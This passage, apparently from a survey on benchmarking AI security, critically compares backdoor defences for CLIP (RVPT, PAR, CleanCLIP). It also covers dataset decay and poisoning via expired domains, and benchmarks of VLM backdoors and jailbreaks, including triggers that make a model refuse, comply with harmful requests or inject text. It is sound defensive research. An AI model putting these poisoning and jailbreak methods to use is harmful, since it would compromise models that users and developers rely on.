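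RVPT freezes all of CLIP's weights and adds trainable vectors, which make up 0.27 per cent of the model's parameters, to every layer of the image encoder after the first three. It trains these vectors on 16 labelled images per class. The training has two opposing goals, which are to label the images correctly and, through the feature-repelling loss, to make the image's internal representation at each layer as unlike the poisoned model's as possible. Zhang and colleagues reason that only features needed for the labels will survive, and that the trigger is not one of them.

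On BadCLIP, RVPT left an ASR of 2.76 per cent with a clean accuracy of 61.8 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of vectors without the repelling term, the ASR stayed at 98.1 per cent.

The comparison with CleanCLIP is uneven because the two defences learn from different data. CleanCLIP gets a large set of captioned pictures from the web, while RVPT gets 16,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and is then tested on ImageNet. Labels alone can greatly reduce the ASR. Ordinary training of the whole image encoder on labelled ImageNet images cut it to 10.1 per cent, although the resulting classifier recognises only a fixed list of classes. Some of RVPT's advantage carries over to other data. After training on ImageNet, it kept the ASR of three older attacks below 3 per cent on two other datasets. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them,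 BadCLIP's ASR rose to 12.8 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 30.8 to 16.8 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues probably copied one baseline in the same paper from Liang and colleagues. For ordinary retraining on CC3M, both papers report an ASR of 92.50 per cent and a clean accuracy of 54.50 per cent, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Liang and colleagues report these figures for a ResNet-50 model, while the rest of Zhang and colleagues' comparison concerns ViT-B/32.

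RVPT's ASR of 2.76 per cent is also compared with two different baselines from the same experiment. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues describes a reduction from 89.70 per cent, the ASR after CleanCLIP. The review *Meta-Research on Backdoors* describes a reduction from 99.83 per cent, the ASR with no defence, but its comparison table sets 2.76 against 89.70 and calls RVPT 32 times better. Zhang and colleagues did not apply RVPT to a model already treated with CleanCLIP, so the drop from 99.83 per cent is RVPT's effect on the backdoor, while the gap to 89.70 per cent is how much better it did than CleanCLIP.

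The ASR without a defence varies by less than 5 points across the four experiments, while the ASR after CleanCLIP varies by 70 points. If CleanCLIP had left an ASR of 19.6 per cent in the RVPT experiment, as it did for Singh and colleagues, RVPT's ASR would have been about 7 times lower than CleanCLIP's instead of 32 times lower. When a paper gives only the ratio to an older defence, its result is subject to all the uncertainty about how well that older defence was run.

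### PAR and its structured triggers

PAR rests on a similar idea but retrains the whole of CLIP, including the text encoder, on captioned images. Its loss is

L(PAR) = L(CLIP) − L(perturb)

where L(CLIP) is the usual contrastive loss and L(perturb) grows as the embeddings move away from those of the poisoned model. Minimising the total therefore pushes the model away from its poisoned state while it relearns to match images with captions. The push stops once the average squared distance passes 2.15. On the scale from 0 to 4, this means that the new embeddings are roughly at right angles to the old ones.

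Singh and colleagues chose 2.15 so that PAR and CleanCLIP would have about the same clean accuracy on one poisoned ResNet-50 model. Matching accuracy is sensible because either defence can lower the ASR further by giving up accuracy. The team also tuned CleanCLIP on that model, then kept both defences' settings for the other attacks.

With BadCLIP on ResNet-50, PAR left an attack success rate of 30.4 per cent, about ten points lower than CleanCLIP. On ViT-B/32, the rate was 18.2 per cent with PAR and 19.6 per cent with CleanCLIP, a difference small enough to be chance. PAR's larger gains are on triggers that Singh and colleagues designed themselves.

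They suspected that CleanCLIP works well against random noise because its image distortions include something similar, which teaches the encoder to ignore such noise. To test this, they replaced the noise in the Blended attack with coloured stripes, pale triangles or the word "Watermarked". The table shows the ASR on ImageNet.

| Overlay | ResNet-50: no defence | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32: no defence | CleanCLIP | PAR |
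|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

On ResNet-50, changing the overlay from noise to stripes raised the ASR after CleanCLIP from 19.5 to 61.8 per cent. In a follow-up experiment, Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions. The ASR for the striped trigger fell to 0.1 per cent, but the text trigger still worked 34.6 per cent of the time because the model had learned to ignore stripes, not structured patterns in general.

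The order of difficulty depends on the encoder. Stripes were the hardest overlay for CleanCLIP on ResNet-50 but the easiest of the three new ones on ViT-B/32, where triangles left an attack success rate of 91.4 per cent. A benchmark with one encoder and one overlay could have shown CleanCLIP stopping Blended almost completely or hardly at all. The overlays differ in strength as well as shape, since the noise made up 20 per cent of the blended image and the stripes only 3 per cent. The table is therefore good evidence that the choice of trigger matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of shape alone.

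PAR beats CleanCLIP in every row, but the same people designed PAR and the triggers, and they looked for triggers that CleanCLIP would miss. The comparable test of PAR was milder, with an attacker poisoning a model again after PAR had cleaned it. A second round of PAR brought the ASR back to 0.1 per cent, though clean accuracy had by then fallen from 58.6 to 48.2 per cent. PAR was also weak against stripes in a small patch instead of an overlay, leaving an ASR of 42.4 per cent on ResNet-50 and 50.1 per cent on ViT-B/32.

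The two teams also disagree about whether a backdoor in CLIP carries over to a VLM built on it. Singh and colleagues argue that their backdoors would not easily do so, because a VLM uses only CLIP's image encoder and the backdoor also needs the text encoder. Zhang and colleagues put a poisoned image encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and found the target class in 95.1 per cent of its captions for images with the trigger. Both could be right, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have used a different attack for this test, one that fits its trigger to the image encoder, whereas most of the triggers in the PAR experiments are fixed patterns.

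### Do the gains vanish under identical conditions?

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* uses BadCLIP as its main example of fragmented testing. It states that when researchers evaluate attacks and defences with identical data splits and prompts, "the reported robustness gains largely disappear." The preprint gives no experiment, figures or citation for this claim.

The preprint also conflates the two BadCLIP attacks. Its case study cites both papers, along with a third on text-based poisoning, for an ASR above 99 per cent at poisoning rates below 1 per cent. Liang and colleagues poisoned 0.3 per cent of their pairs, which fits that poisoning rate, but they reported an ASR of 98.8 per cent. The higher ASR fits Bai and colleagues, whose attack doesn't poison any of CLIP's training data. The preprint also says that the original BadCLIP evaluation relied on image-text retrieval, but both BadCLIP papers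 mainly tested image classification.

The primary papers point to a different cause, probably how aggressively each team ran CleanCLIP, together with how it built the poisoned model. Each paper compared the defences on the same poisoned model with the same test and still found gains. These were large for RVPT, moderate for PAR on ResNet-50 and negligible for PAR against BadCLIP on ViT-B/32. Prompts seem to matter little, at least for RVPT. Zhang and colleagues tried three caption templates, one of them just the class name after a row of hash signs, and BadCLIP's ASR after RVPT stayed between 2.8 and 3.8 per cent. The preprint is right that the published figures can't be compared directly across papers, but it has not shown that the gains are an artefact.

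A direct comparison of RVPT and PAR would help, but neither paper contains one. Singh and colleagues left RVPT out because its code was not available, and Zhang and colleagues have since published it. The comparison would still need another poisoned model, because the one Singh and colleagues downloaded uses ResNet-50, while RVPT adds its vectors to the layers of a vision transformer. Singh and colleagues also had to leave the BadCLIP result blank for RoCLIP, an older defence, because it trains on the poisoned data, which the download did not include.

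## Fixing the threat model, the data and the poisoned models

The teams that tested CleanCLIP against BadCLIP probably got different results partly because they built some of the poisoned models from their own samples of CC3M. A benchmark can remove this source of disagreement by fixing in advance what the attacker can do, which data everyone uses and, for backdoors, the poisoned models themselves.

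### The attacker's record

A threat model is easiest to reuse as a short record with the same fields for every attack. The record should include the four fields that *Meta-Research on Backdoors* recommends (access, budget, trigger and stage). It should also include the attacker's goal, the kinds of data the attacker controls and the number of attempts, because each of these can change the ASR.

The table gives such a record for two attacks on CLIP that Zhang and colleagues used to test RVPT. One is the BadNets backdoor. The other alters images using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image's colour values in the direction that most increases the model's error.

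| Field | Backdoor | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The model labels any image with the trigger "banana" | The model gives any wrong label |
| Data controlled | Training images and their captions, plus the test image | The test image only |
| Access | Training data | The model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error |
| Stage | Further training of OpenAI's public CLIP model | Use of the finished model |
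| Budget | 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs; a 16-pixel patch as the trigger | At most 8/255 per colour value, over 10 steps |
| Attempts | One per test image | Number of restarts not given |

RVPT cut the backdoor's attack success rate from 82.7 to 0.05 per cent. It didn't help against adversarial examples, of which CLIP labelled 4.4 per cent correctly without RVPT and 4.1 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues state that RVPT does not defend against such examples. The claim that it "protects CLIP from manipulated images" would therefore be true for the backdoor record but false for the adversarial-example record.

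These two attacks differ in most fields, but changing just one can alter the results. In *BackdoorMBTI*, a toolkit for testing backdoor defences, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied only the poisoning rate in one experiment. The ASR was 75.4 per cent with 0.5 per cent of the training data poisoned and 95.7 per cent with 10 per cent poisoned. A defence that reduced the ASR to 10 per cent would have lowered it by about 65 percentage points in the first case and 86 in the second.

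Which data the attacker controls also matters. In the backdoor above, the attacker writes the captions of the poisoned pairs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can replace pictures on the web but can't change the captions that a dataset's maintainers have already published. A filter that looks for rewritten captions might stop the first attacker but would miss the second.

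For altered images, the attacker's goal is an easy field to overlook. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label, such as "teapot", can't succeed more often with a given set of images than one who accepts any wrong label. A team could therefore report a lower ASR just by giving the attacker the harder goal.

### What has to stay the same in the data

Besides the images, a benchmark's maintainers have to fix the split between training and test examples, the captions, the templates that turn labels into captions, and the code that prepares the images. They need a licence that lets others use all of this. They also need a checksum for each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does.

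Preprocessing code can change an attack without anyone noticing. A 16-pixel-square patch covers about 0.5 per cent of a 224-pixel-square image, a common input size for CLIP. If someone adds the patch to a 448-pixel-square image and then shrinks the image to 224 pixels, the patch is only 8 pixels wide and has a quarter of the intended area.

Yu and colleagues' toolkit picks the examples to poison using the poisoning rate and a random seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. Everyone must have the same examples in the same order for this to work. If some are missing, the same seed can produce a different selection.

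Fixing the data is rarely a problem with CIFAR-10. Its 60,000 images are 32 pixels square and take up about 184 megabytes uncompressed, so everyone can download the same files. The images in LAION-5B, a web-scale set of image-text pairs, would take up several hundred terabytes, according to Carlini and colleagues. The maintainers of such sets usually publish a list of links and captions instead, and each team downloads the images itself. Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for this.

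### Dead links and changed pictures

According to *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), links stop working over time, so each research group gets a different version of the dataset. The table compares copies of CC3M and its larger successor, CC12M. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used archived copies from 2021 to reduce this problem, while *DialogCC* (2022) and *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) used data downloaded from the links.

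| Copy | CC3M pairs | CC12M pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 3.3 million | 12.4 million |
| Archive from 2021 | 2.9 million | 10.9 million |
| *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, published 2022 | not given | 9.7 million |
| *DialogCC*, downloaded March 2023 | 2.8 million | not given |
| *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, published 2026 | 1.7 million | 7.3 million |

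The last copy contains about half of CC3M and 59 per cent of CC12M. Some of the missing pictures may still be online, since servers also block automated downloads. Older material is generally harder to retrieve, at least for web text. In August 2026, *RefinedGAW* (2026) could still retrieve 75 per cent of a sample of web pages archived in June 2025, but only 19 per cent of those archived in February 2013.

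A working link may also lead to a different picture. Carlini and colleagues compared a copy of CC3M from 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical. Many of the others may just have been resized or saved in another format. Even so, counting live links greatly overstates how much of an old experiment someone could repeat exactly.

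Dead links can change the attack as well as the data. Suppose a benchmark stores its 1,500 poisoned images but leaves each team to download the other 498,500 pairs. If half of the download links fail, the poisoning rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, which didn't involve CLIP, doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent raised the ASR from 75.4 to 85.3 per cent.

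Replacing dead links with new ones keeps a dataset the same size but changes its contents. The downloader in *Theia* (2026) works this way, drawing on spare links until it has exactly 100,000 images. The images that disappear can also differ slightly from the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that images that failed to download were on average larger, had more faces and matched their captions better.

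Checksums at least reveal what has changed. The maintainers of CC3M, CC12M and several LAION datasets published checksums for the images after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But a checksum can't restore a lost image, and a team that kept only exact matches in 2023 would have been left with a third of CC3M. Looser checks that tolerate resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image that passes them.

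Anyone can buy an expired web domain and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 1,000 dollars would buy control of at least 0.08 per cent of CC3M's images. Bansal and colleagues poisoned a smaller share, 0.05 per cent, though they also rewrote the captions. So an outsider could conceivably plant a second backdoor in the "clean" part of a benchmark.

Regular maintenance helps a little. *VisoGender* (2023), a gender-bias test that links to its pictures, promised to check the links every six months. Such checks can detect a missing picture, but replacing it requires a stored copy.

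### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B, compiled by the non-profit LAION, originally listed 5.85 billion links with captions. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) took its datasets offline and stated that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of this material. It also urged people with copies to delete them or remove the suspect links.

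The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months later. LAION (2024) compared checksums of its images and links with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without opening them. It had computed the image checksums in 2023 to guard against the kind of tampering that Carlini and colleagues describe.

LAION also removed many other pairs as a precaution. One version of the new dataset leaves out 65 million pairs, and a stricter version, which excludes most sexual content, leaves out 176 million, or about 3 per cent. Both are subsets of the original, but the announced total of 5.53 billion pairs is about 150 million lower than would remain after the larger removal. A benchmark should therefore specify the exact file it uses, not just the name "Re-LAION-5B".

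Researchers can no longer use the official release to repeat an experiment on the full original dataset. For a smaller benchmark, dead links probably matter more than the cleaning. The stricter version's filters would remove about 15,000 pairs from a random sample of 500,000. Dead links would remove about 50,000 at the 10 per cent rate that *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found.

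Teams that kept a list of the pairs they used can compare it with the new dataset and rerun old and new defences on the pairs that remain. Without such a list, a team can't tell which data from an old experiment is missing.

Trained models can disappear too. The Stanford report recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

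### A model file or a recipe

The maintainers of a backdoor benchmark can release either the finished poisoned model or the poisoned data with instructions for training on it.

A recipe for poisoning CLIP can't start from scratch, because OpenAI has never released the training data. Zhang and colleagues instead trained OpenAI's public model for five passes over their 500,000 pairs, or 2.5 million examples in all. In their experiments, CleanCLIP took just under four hours to process the same number of examples, so poisoning one model probably takes a few hours as well. Six attacks on three image encoders, each with three random seeds, would require 54 models and, at four hours each, nine days of computing, whereas downloading a finished model takes minutes.

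A shared file also removes differences between models that are supposed to be equivalent. Yu and colleagues used the BadNets attack to make eight poisoned image classifiers that differed only in how long they trained. The ASR was at least 99.96 per cent for all eight before any defence. After the same amount of further training on clean data, it ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 per cent. Some of this spread may be due to chance in the further training, since each model had only one run. But the experiment suggests that poisoned models with the same ASR before a defence can respond differently to that defence.

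If a benchmark releases only one poisoned model, a team may tune its defence to that model's quirks. Releasing several, trained with different seeds, would reduce this risk and show how much the results vary.

Testing a data filter, or a defence that runs only on another type of image encoder, requires the recipe. Two of the seven defences in Yu and colleagues' toolkit need the poisoned training set. A good benchmark should therefore supply both the recipe and the file, with the file as the standard for comparison. It should also state the clean accuracy and ASR a rebuilt model should reach, although the eight classifiers show that matching these figures is only a first check.

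Someone could pass off a released poisoned file as an ordinary CLIP model, and a released recipe could help an attacker poison a new one. A harmless target such as "banana" limits the damage. A chatbot with a trigger that switches off its refusals is more dangerous and could reasonably be shared only with researchers who identify themselves. LAION already asks users of its cleaned datasets for their affiliation.

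### Poisoned data and models in BackdoorMBTI

Yu and colleagues provide poisoned datasets and poisoned models. Their toolkit covers 11 public datasets and 17 attacks, of which eight target images, five text and four audio. It loads and standardises the data, and can add noise or wrong labels. It then plants the triggers, changes the labels where the attack requires it, trains the model, applies a defence and measures the result.

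The toolkit creates the poisoned dataset before training. Yu and colleagues did this to save time, but it also gives other teams a fixed dataset to reuse. Attacks that interfere with the training process itself have separate training code, because poisoned data alone can't reproduce them.

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 to classify images, the language model BERT to classify text as positive or negative, and a small network to recognise spoken commands. The attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training data. The table gives the ASR for one attack on each kind of data, with clean accuracy in brackets.

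| Defence | Images, BadNets | Text, BadNets | Audio, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% (77.1%) | 99.8% (85.8%) | 95.6% (89.6%) |
| Fine-tuning | 3.5% (78.4%) | 17.8% (79.6%) | 0.3% (91.0%) |
| ABL | 0.0% (54.1%) | 100.0% (49.0%) | 93.5% (81.1%) |
| Fine-pruning | 2.4% (70.2%) | 0.0% (50.9%) | 1.3% (71.9%) |

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean data, was the most consistent of these defences. ABL, which is designed to identify poisoned examples during training and make the model unlearn them, removed the image backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 23 points. It did not remove the text and audio backdoors. A defence developed for one kind of data may therefore need changes before it works on another.

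Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network, seems to fail on text despite a perfect ASR against one attack. Its clean accuracy in that test was 50.9 per cent, about what a model would get by giving every text the same label. Against another text attack, AddSent, it had the same clean accuracy but an ASR of 100 per cent. The model probably always gave one answer, which was the attacker's target in one test but not in the other. Yu and colleagues also count fine-pruning as a failure on text, which they attribute to their version pruning a type of layer that BERT doesn't have.

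They also report that methods for detecting poisoned examples benefit from wrong labels in the training data. Detection accuracy averaged 62.8 per cent on normal data and 68.2 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because a detector can have high accuracy without finding any poisoned examples. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is right 90 per cent of the time.

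The toolkit avoids most of the trouble with links because Yu and colleagues chose datasets that are easy to obtain. But "multimodal" in its title mostly means it handles several kinds of data. The main experiments test image, text and audio classifiers separately, and none uses a model such as CLIP that relates images to text. Yu and colleagues list contrastive learning and answering questions about images among the tasks the toolkit supports, but report no results for either.

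### Pictures that a benchmark can't republish

A benchmark might be unable to distribute its own images, more because of copyright, privacy and criminal law than because of storage. If the pictures in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, a sample of 500,000 takes up tens of gigabytes, which is easy to host.

A dataset's licence may not cover its images. LAION released its original datasets under a permissive licence, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that the images and captions often have their own copyrights. It proposes using images with Creative Commons licences, which people can store and redistribute, though someone often has to produce suitable captions for them. A benchmark built from these images would be less like the web data on which companies train CLIP-type models, but other teams could obtain exactly the same files. *LAION-400M* (2021) lists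 the type of Creative Commons licence where an image has one, which would help teams select suitable images.

A benchmark's maintainers must be able to delete pictures after publication to protect privacy, so they can't promise that the data will never change. During LAION's review, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION removed the links that matched, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them. When maintainers delete pictures from a benchmark, they can commit to releasing the reduced dataset as a new version and rerunning the older defences on it.

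Even a list of deletions can cause harm, because people can use it to find the deleted material. LAION removed the 2,236 suspect links together with tens of millions of harmless ones, so that comparing the old and new lists doesn't reveal which links were suspect. A benchmark with a few thousand images has far fewer harmless images to remove alongside the suspect ones, so its maintainers may have to keep the details private.

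Public benchmarks can't include images of child sexual abuse, because distributing them is illegal in the United States and most other jurisdictions (Axios, *Child abuse images found in AI training data*, 2023). To test whether a filter blocks such images, researchers have to use harmless substitutes or work with an organisation that holds checksums of known images.

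## Running past attacks on new models and defences

A benchmark with fixed data and poisoned models still needs a way to run old attacks on newer models and defences. How well this works depends on whether the maintainers saved finished attack examples, the code that produced them, or both.

### Stored inputs and stored procedures

A stored input is a finished attack example, such as an altered photograph, while a stored procedure is code that generates a new example for each model or defence.

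Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, released 47,524 stored inputs for VLMs, each an image with a prompt. They generated these inputs with five published jailbreak methods against six open models, partly so that smaller research groups would not need the computing power to do it themselves. Anyone who can send images and text to a VLM can run this same set of attacks.

A stored input may fool only the model it was built for. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that one CLIP model labels it "teapot", but a newer CLIP model labels the same file "cat". The newer model may be more robust, or it may be just as easy to fool with a slightly different alteration. A stored attack procedure can search for that alteration, but it takes longer to run than testing a stored input and usually needs more access to the model.

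| | Stored inputs | Stored procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same between tests | The images and prompts | The attacker's limits and effort |
| Access needed | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Often the model's gradients, or many queries |
| Computing cost | One answer per example | Often many steps per example |
| What a failed attack means | This example didn't work | The search found nothing that worked |

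A benchmark can supply a backdoor attack as either a poisoned model file or a recipe for making one. In both cases, it also needs test inputs that contain the trigger.

A benchmark should keep both the stored attack inputs and the procedure that generates them where it can. The stored inputs give a quick first test and help check the code. If rerunning the procedure on the original model gives a much lower attack success rate than the stored inputs do, the code or its settings have probably changed.

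### A rerun in five steps

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 altered images that jailbreak an older VLM, and a team wants to use them to test a new input filter on a newer VLM.

1. **Load the attack.** The team compares the files with their checksums and, if the older VLM is still available, confirms that the images still work on it.
2. **Adapt it to the new model's input format.** The new VLM may expect a different image size, or different markers around the prompt. The team changes only what the model requires and records each change.
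3. **Confirm that it works with no defence.** The team runs all 1,000 images on the new VLM without the filter.
4. **Apply the defence.** The team switches on the filter and changes nothing else.
5. **Measure again.** The team runs the same images with the same judge, and also measures performance on ordinary inputs.

The third step is easy to skip, but the result is hard to interpret without it. Suppose the ASR with the filter is 2 per cent. If the ASR without the filter was 90 per cent, the filter stopped nearly all the attacks that would have worked. If it was 4 per cent, the filter stopped only half of the few that would have worked. If no image worked on the new VLM without the filter, the ASR would be 0 per cent even with a filter that did nothing.

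The number of working attacks also limits how much the test can show. If 30 images work without the filter and the filter stops all 30, the true share that gets past it could be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the filter stops all of 300 working images, that upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. A benchmark could set a minimum number of working attacks and leave a cell blank when too few work on a model.

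Jailbreak tests also need a measurement with no attack, because the baseline ASR isn't always zero. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) gives an example with the VLM InstructBLIP. The defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image and can destroy an attacker's small changes in the process. The table shows the ASR on three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with JPEG (quality 90) |
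|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 62.1% | 77.9% | 60.8% |
| HarmBench | 56.3% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 63.0% | 70.3% | 66.7% |

On AdvBench, an ASR of 60.8 per cent looks like a failure, but it is slightly below the rate with no attack. The compression removed the whole effect of the altered image, and what remains is InstructBLIP's own willingness to answer. One way to express this is

share of the attack's effect removed = (A − D) / (A − B)

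where A is the ASR under attack with no defence, D is the ASR under attack with the defence, and B is the ASR with no attack. The share is slightly over 100 per cent on AdvBench, but only 40 per cent on HarmBench and 49 per cent on JailbreakBench. The paper, which proposes a different attack, concludes that compression makes this one nearly ineffective. Its own figures support that for AdvBench but not for the other two collections.

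### Attacks that never worked in BackdoorVLM

The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* shows how often an established attack can fail on a new kind of model. It covers 12 attacks, of which three put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both. The attacker has one of five goals:

- **targeted refusal:** the model answers with a fixed refusal;
- **malicious injection:** it adds the attacker's sentence to a normal answer;
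- **jailbreak:** it complies with harmful requests;
- **concept substitution:** it calls a car a banana;
- **perceptual hijack:** it describes the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture shows.

The team tested two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. They took 20,000 clean training examples from three datasets and, in the main experiments, added about 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1 per cent. The next table gives the ASR for targeted refusal, including a second experiment on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1,000 poisoned examples.

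| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, about 1% poisoned | Qwen2.5-VL, about 1% poisoned | LLaVA-1.5, about 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise (BadNets) | 0.0% | 5.2% | 99.0% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 0.0% | 14.0% | 98.8% |
| Faint overlay of another picture (Blended) | 97.3% | 64.3% | 99.4% |
| One odd word in the prompt | 100.0% | 99.9% | not tested |

At the lower poisoning rate, the patch trigger never worked on LLaVA-1.5, so even a defence that does nothing would get an ASR of 0 per cent. Averaging over several attacks makes this problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. Over the three image triggers, the same defence would have an average ASR of 99 per cent on the heavily poisoned LLaVA-1.5, but only 32 per cent on the lightly poisoned one.

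Raising the poisoning rate makes the patch usable as a test, but it also gives the attacker a larger budget. The 5 per cent version should therefore have its own column in the benchmark, with its own threat model.

For the jailbreak goal, the patch had an ASR of 32.3 per cent on the lightly poisoned LLaVA-1.5. The same model complied with 26.1 per cent of the requests without the patch, so the trigger added only about 6 points.

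Success also depends on which parts of the model the attacker trains. With 5 per cent poisoning, the patch made LLaVA-1.5 describe the Mona Lisa in 45.7 per cent of cases when the team trained only the language model, and in 98.4 per cent when it trained every part. Someone who rebuilds the attack from a description that omits this detail could get a much weaker backdoor.

Some attacks can't be used for every goal, so the team ran 51 of the 60 possible combinations of attack and goal on each VLM. It also simplified two attacks, ImgTrojan and MABA, to fit them into the benchmark, so its results for them aren't directly comparable with those in the original papers. The team planned to release its poisoned models, which would let others start a rerun at the third step. It acknowledges that the benchmark lacks good support for testing defences.

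### RobustBench and AutoAttack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) already does much of this for image classifiers. Two earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2018, compared defences against adversarial examples, but each had a deadline and so covered only the defences of its time. A website called RobustML collected claims about defences but relied on volunteers to test them, which they did too rarely. *RobustBench* combines three fixed parts and stays open to new entries.

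The first part is a limit on how far the attacker may change each colour value: 8/255 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. (Separate rankings use a limit on the total size of the change.) The second is a stored procedure, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a row:

1. a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size;
2. the same attack with a different measure of the model's error;
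3. an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only tries changes and observes the model's output.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images where the previous attacks failed. The score is the share of images the model still classifies correctly after all four. An image counts against the defence if any attack succeeds, so a weakness to one attack isn't offset by resistance to the others. AutoAttack needs no tuning, which leaves a team less room to choose settings that favour its own defence.

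The third part is a public collection of defended models, which lets researchers run a new attack on old defences. By 2021 it held more than 80 models, and the rankings covered more than 120. The collection took up about 24 gigabytes and cost 2 dollars a month to store. The RobustBench team also tests submitted models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on their builders' scores.

An AutoAttack score is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack might succeed on inputs where AutoAttack failed. One defence had 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack in its original paper. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 per cent, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4 per cent.

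Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack did much better on this model than the gradient attacks' results would predict, which suggested that the model's gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The rankings show each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so a stronger attack can correct an old result while the AutoAttack score remains available for comparing models.

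This reliability depends on excluding some defences. RobustBench doesn't accept models that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust, and that no standard procedure tests them reliably.

Input formats differ even among ordinary classifiers. ImageNet models shrink and crop pictures in different ways, which makes the attacks on them "not fully comparable". The team accepted these differences as part of each model's design. It also found that clean accuracy changed by up to 0.16 points between versions of the same software library, probably because they resize images slightly differently. It therefore kept the versions constant.

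### Which assumptions fail for multimodal models

RobustBench assumes that the attacker can make only small changes to an image's pixels. This assumption suits adversarial examples, but it doesn't fit many multimodal jailbreaks. Three of the five methods in PHANTOM put harmful text inside an image, for instance as a flowchart. There may be no original photograph to compare the image with, and the attacker has no reason to hide the text. A benchmark for these attacks has to limit something else, such as the number of tries.

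The procedure also gets most of its strength from gradients, which hosted models, those that users can reach only through a company's servers, don't provide. Gradients are also less useful for attacking text prompts, because an attacker can change a colour value by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word or character. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, which would exclude them under RobustBench's rules.

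Finally, AutoAttack works by pushing the correct label's score below another label's, so it needs a fixed list of class labels with a score for each. A VLM that generates free-form text has no such list, so attacking it requires a different objective, and the benchmark needs a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded.

CLIP is an easier case because it scores a fixed list of captions, but researchers may still run only part of AutoAttack. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports AutoAttack results for a CLIP defence but uses only the two versions of projected gradient descent, to limit computation. Without Square Attack, the warning about misleading gradients can't appear. A score labelled "AutoAttack" in such a paper is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on RobustBench.

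### Resizing and tiling

VLMs usually resize an image before processing it, and many recent models also cut large images into tiles. The rules differ between models. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the LFM2 vision model processes images of up to 512 × 512 pixels whole and cuts larger ones into 2 to 10 tiles of that size. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a model that uses up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that the developers' tiling method sometimes rescaled small images by large factors.

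Two image encoders can receive quite different pixels from the same stored file. One model may split the attacker's pattern between tiles, while another may process it at two scales.

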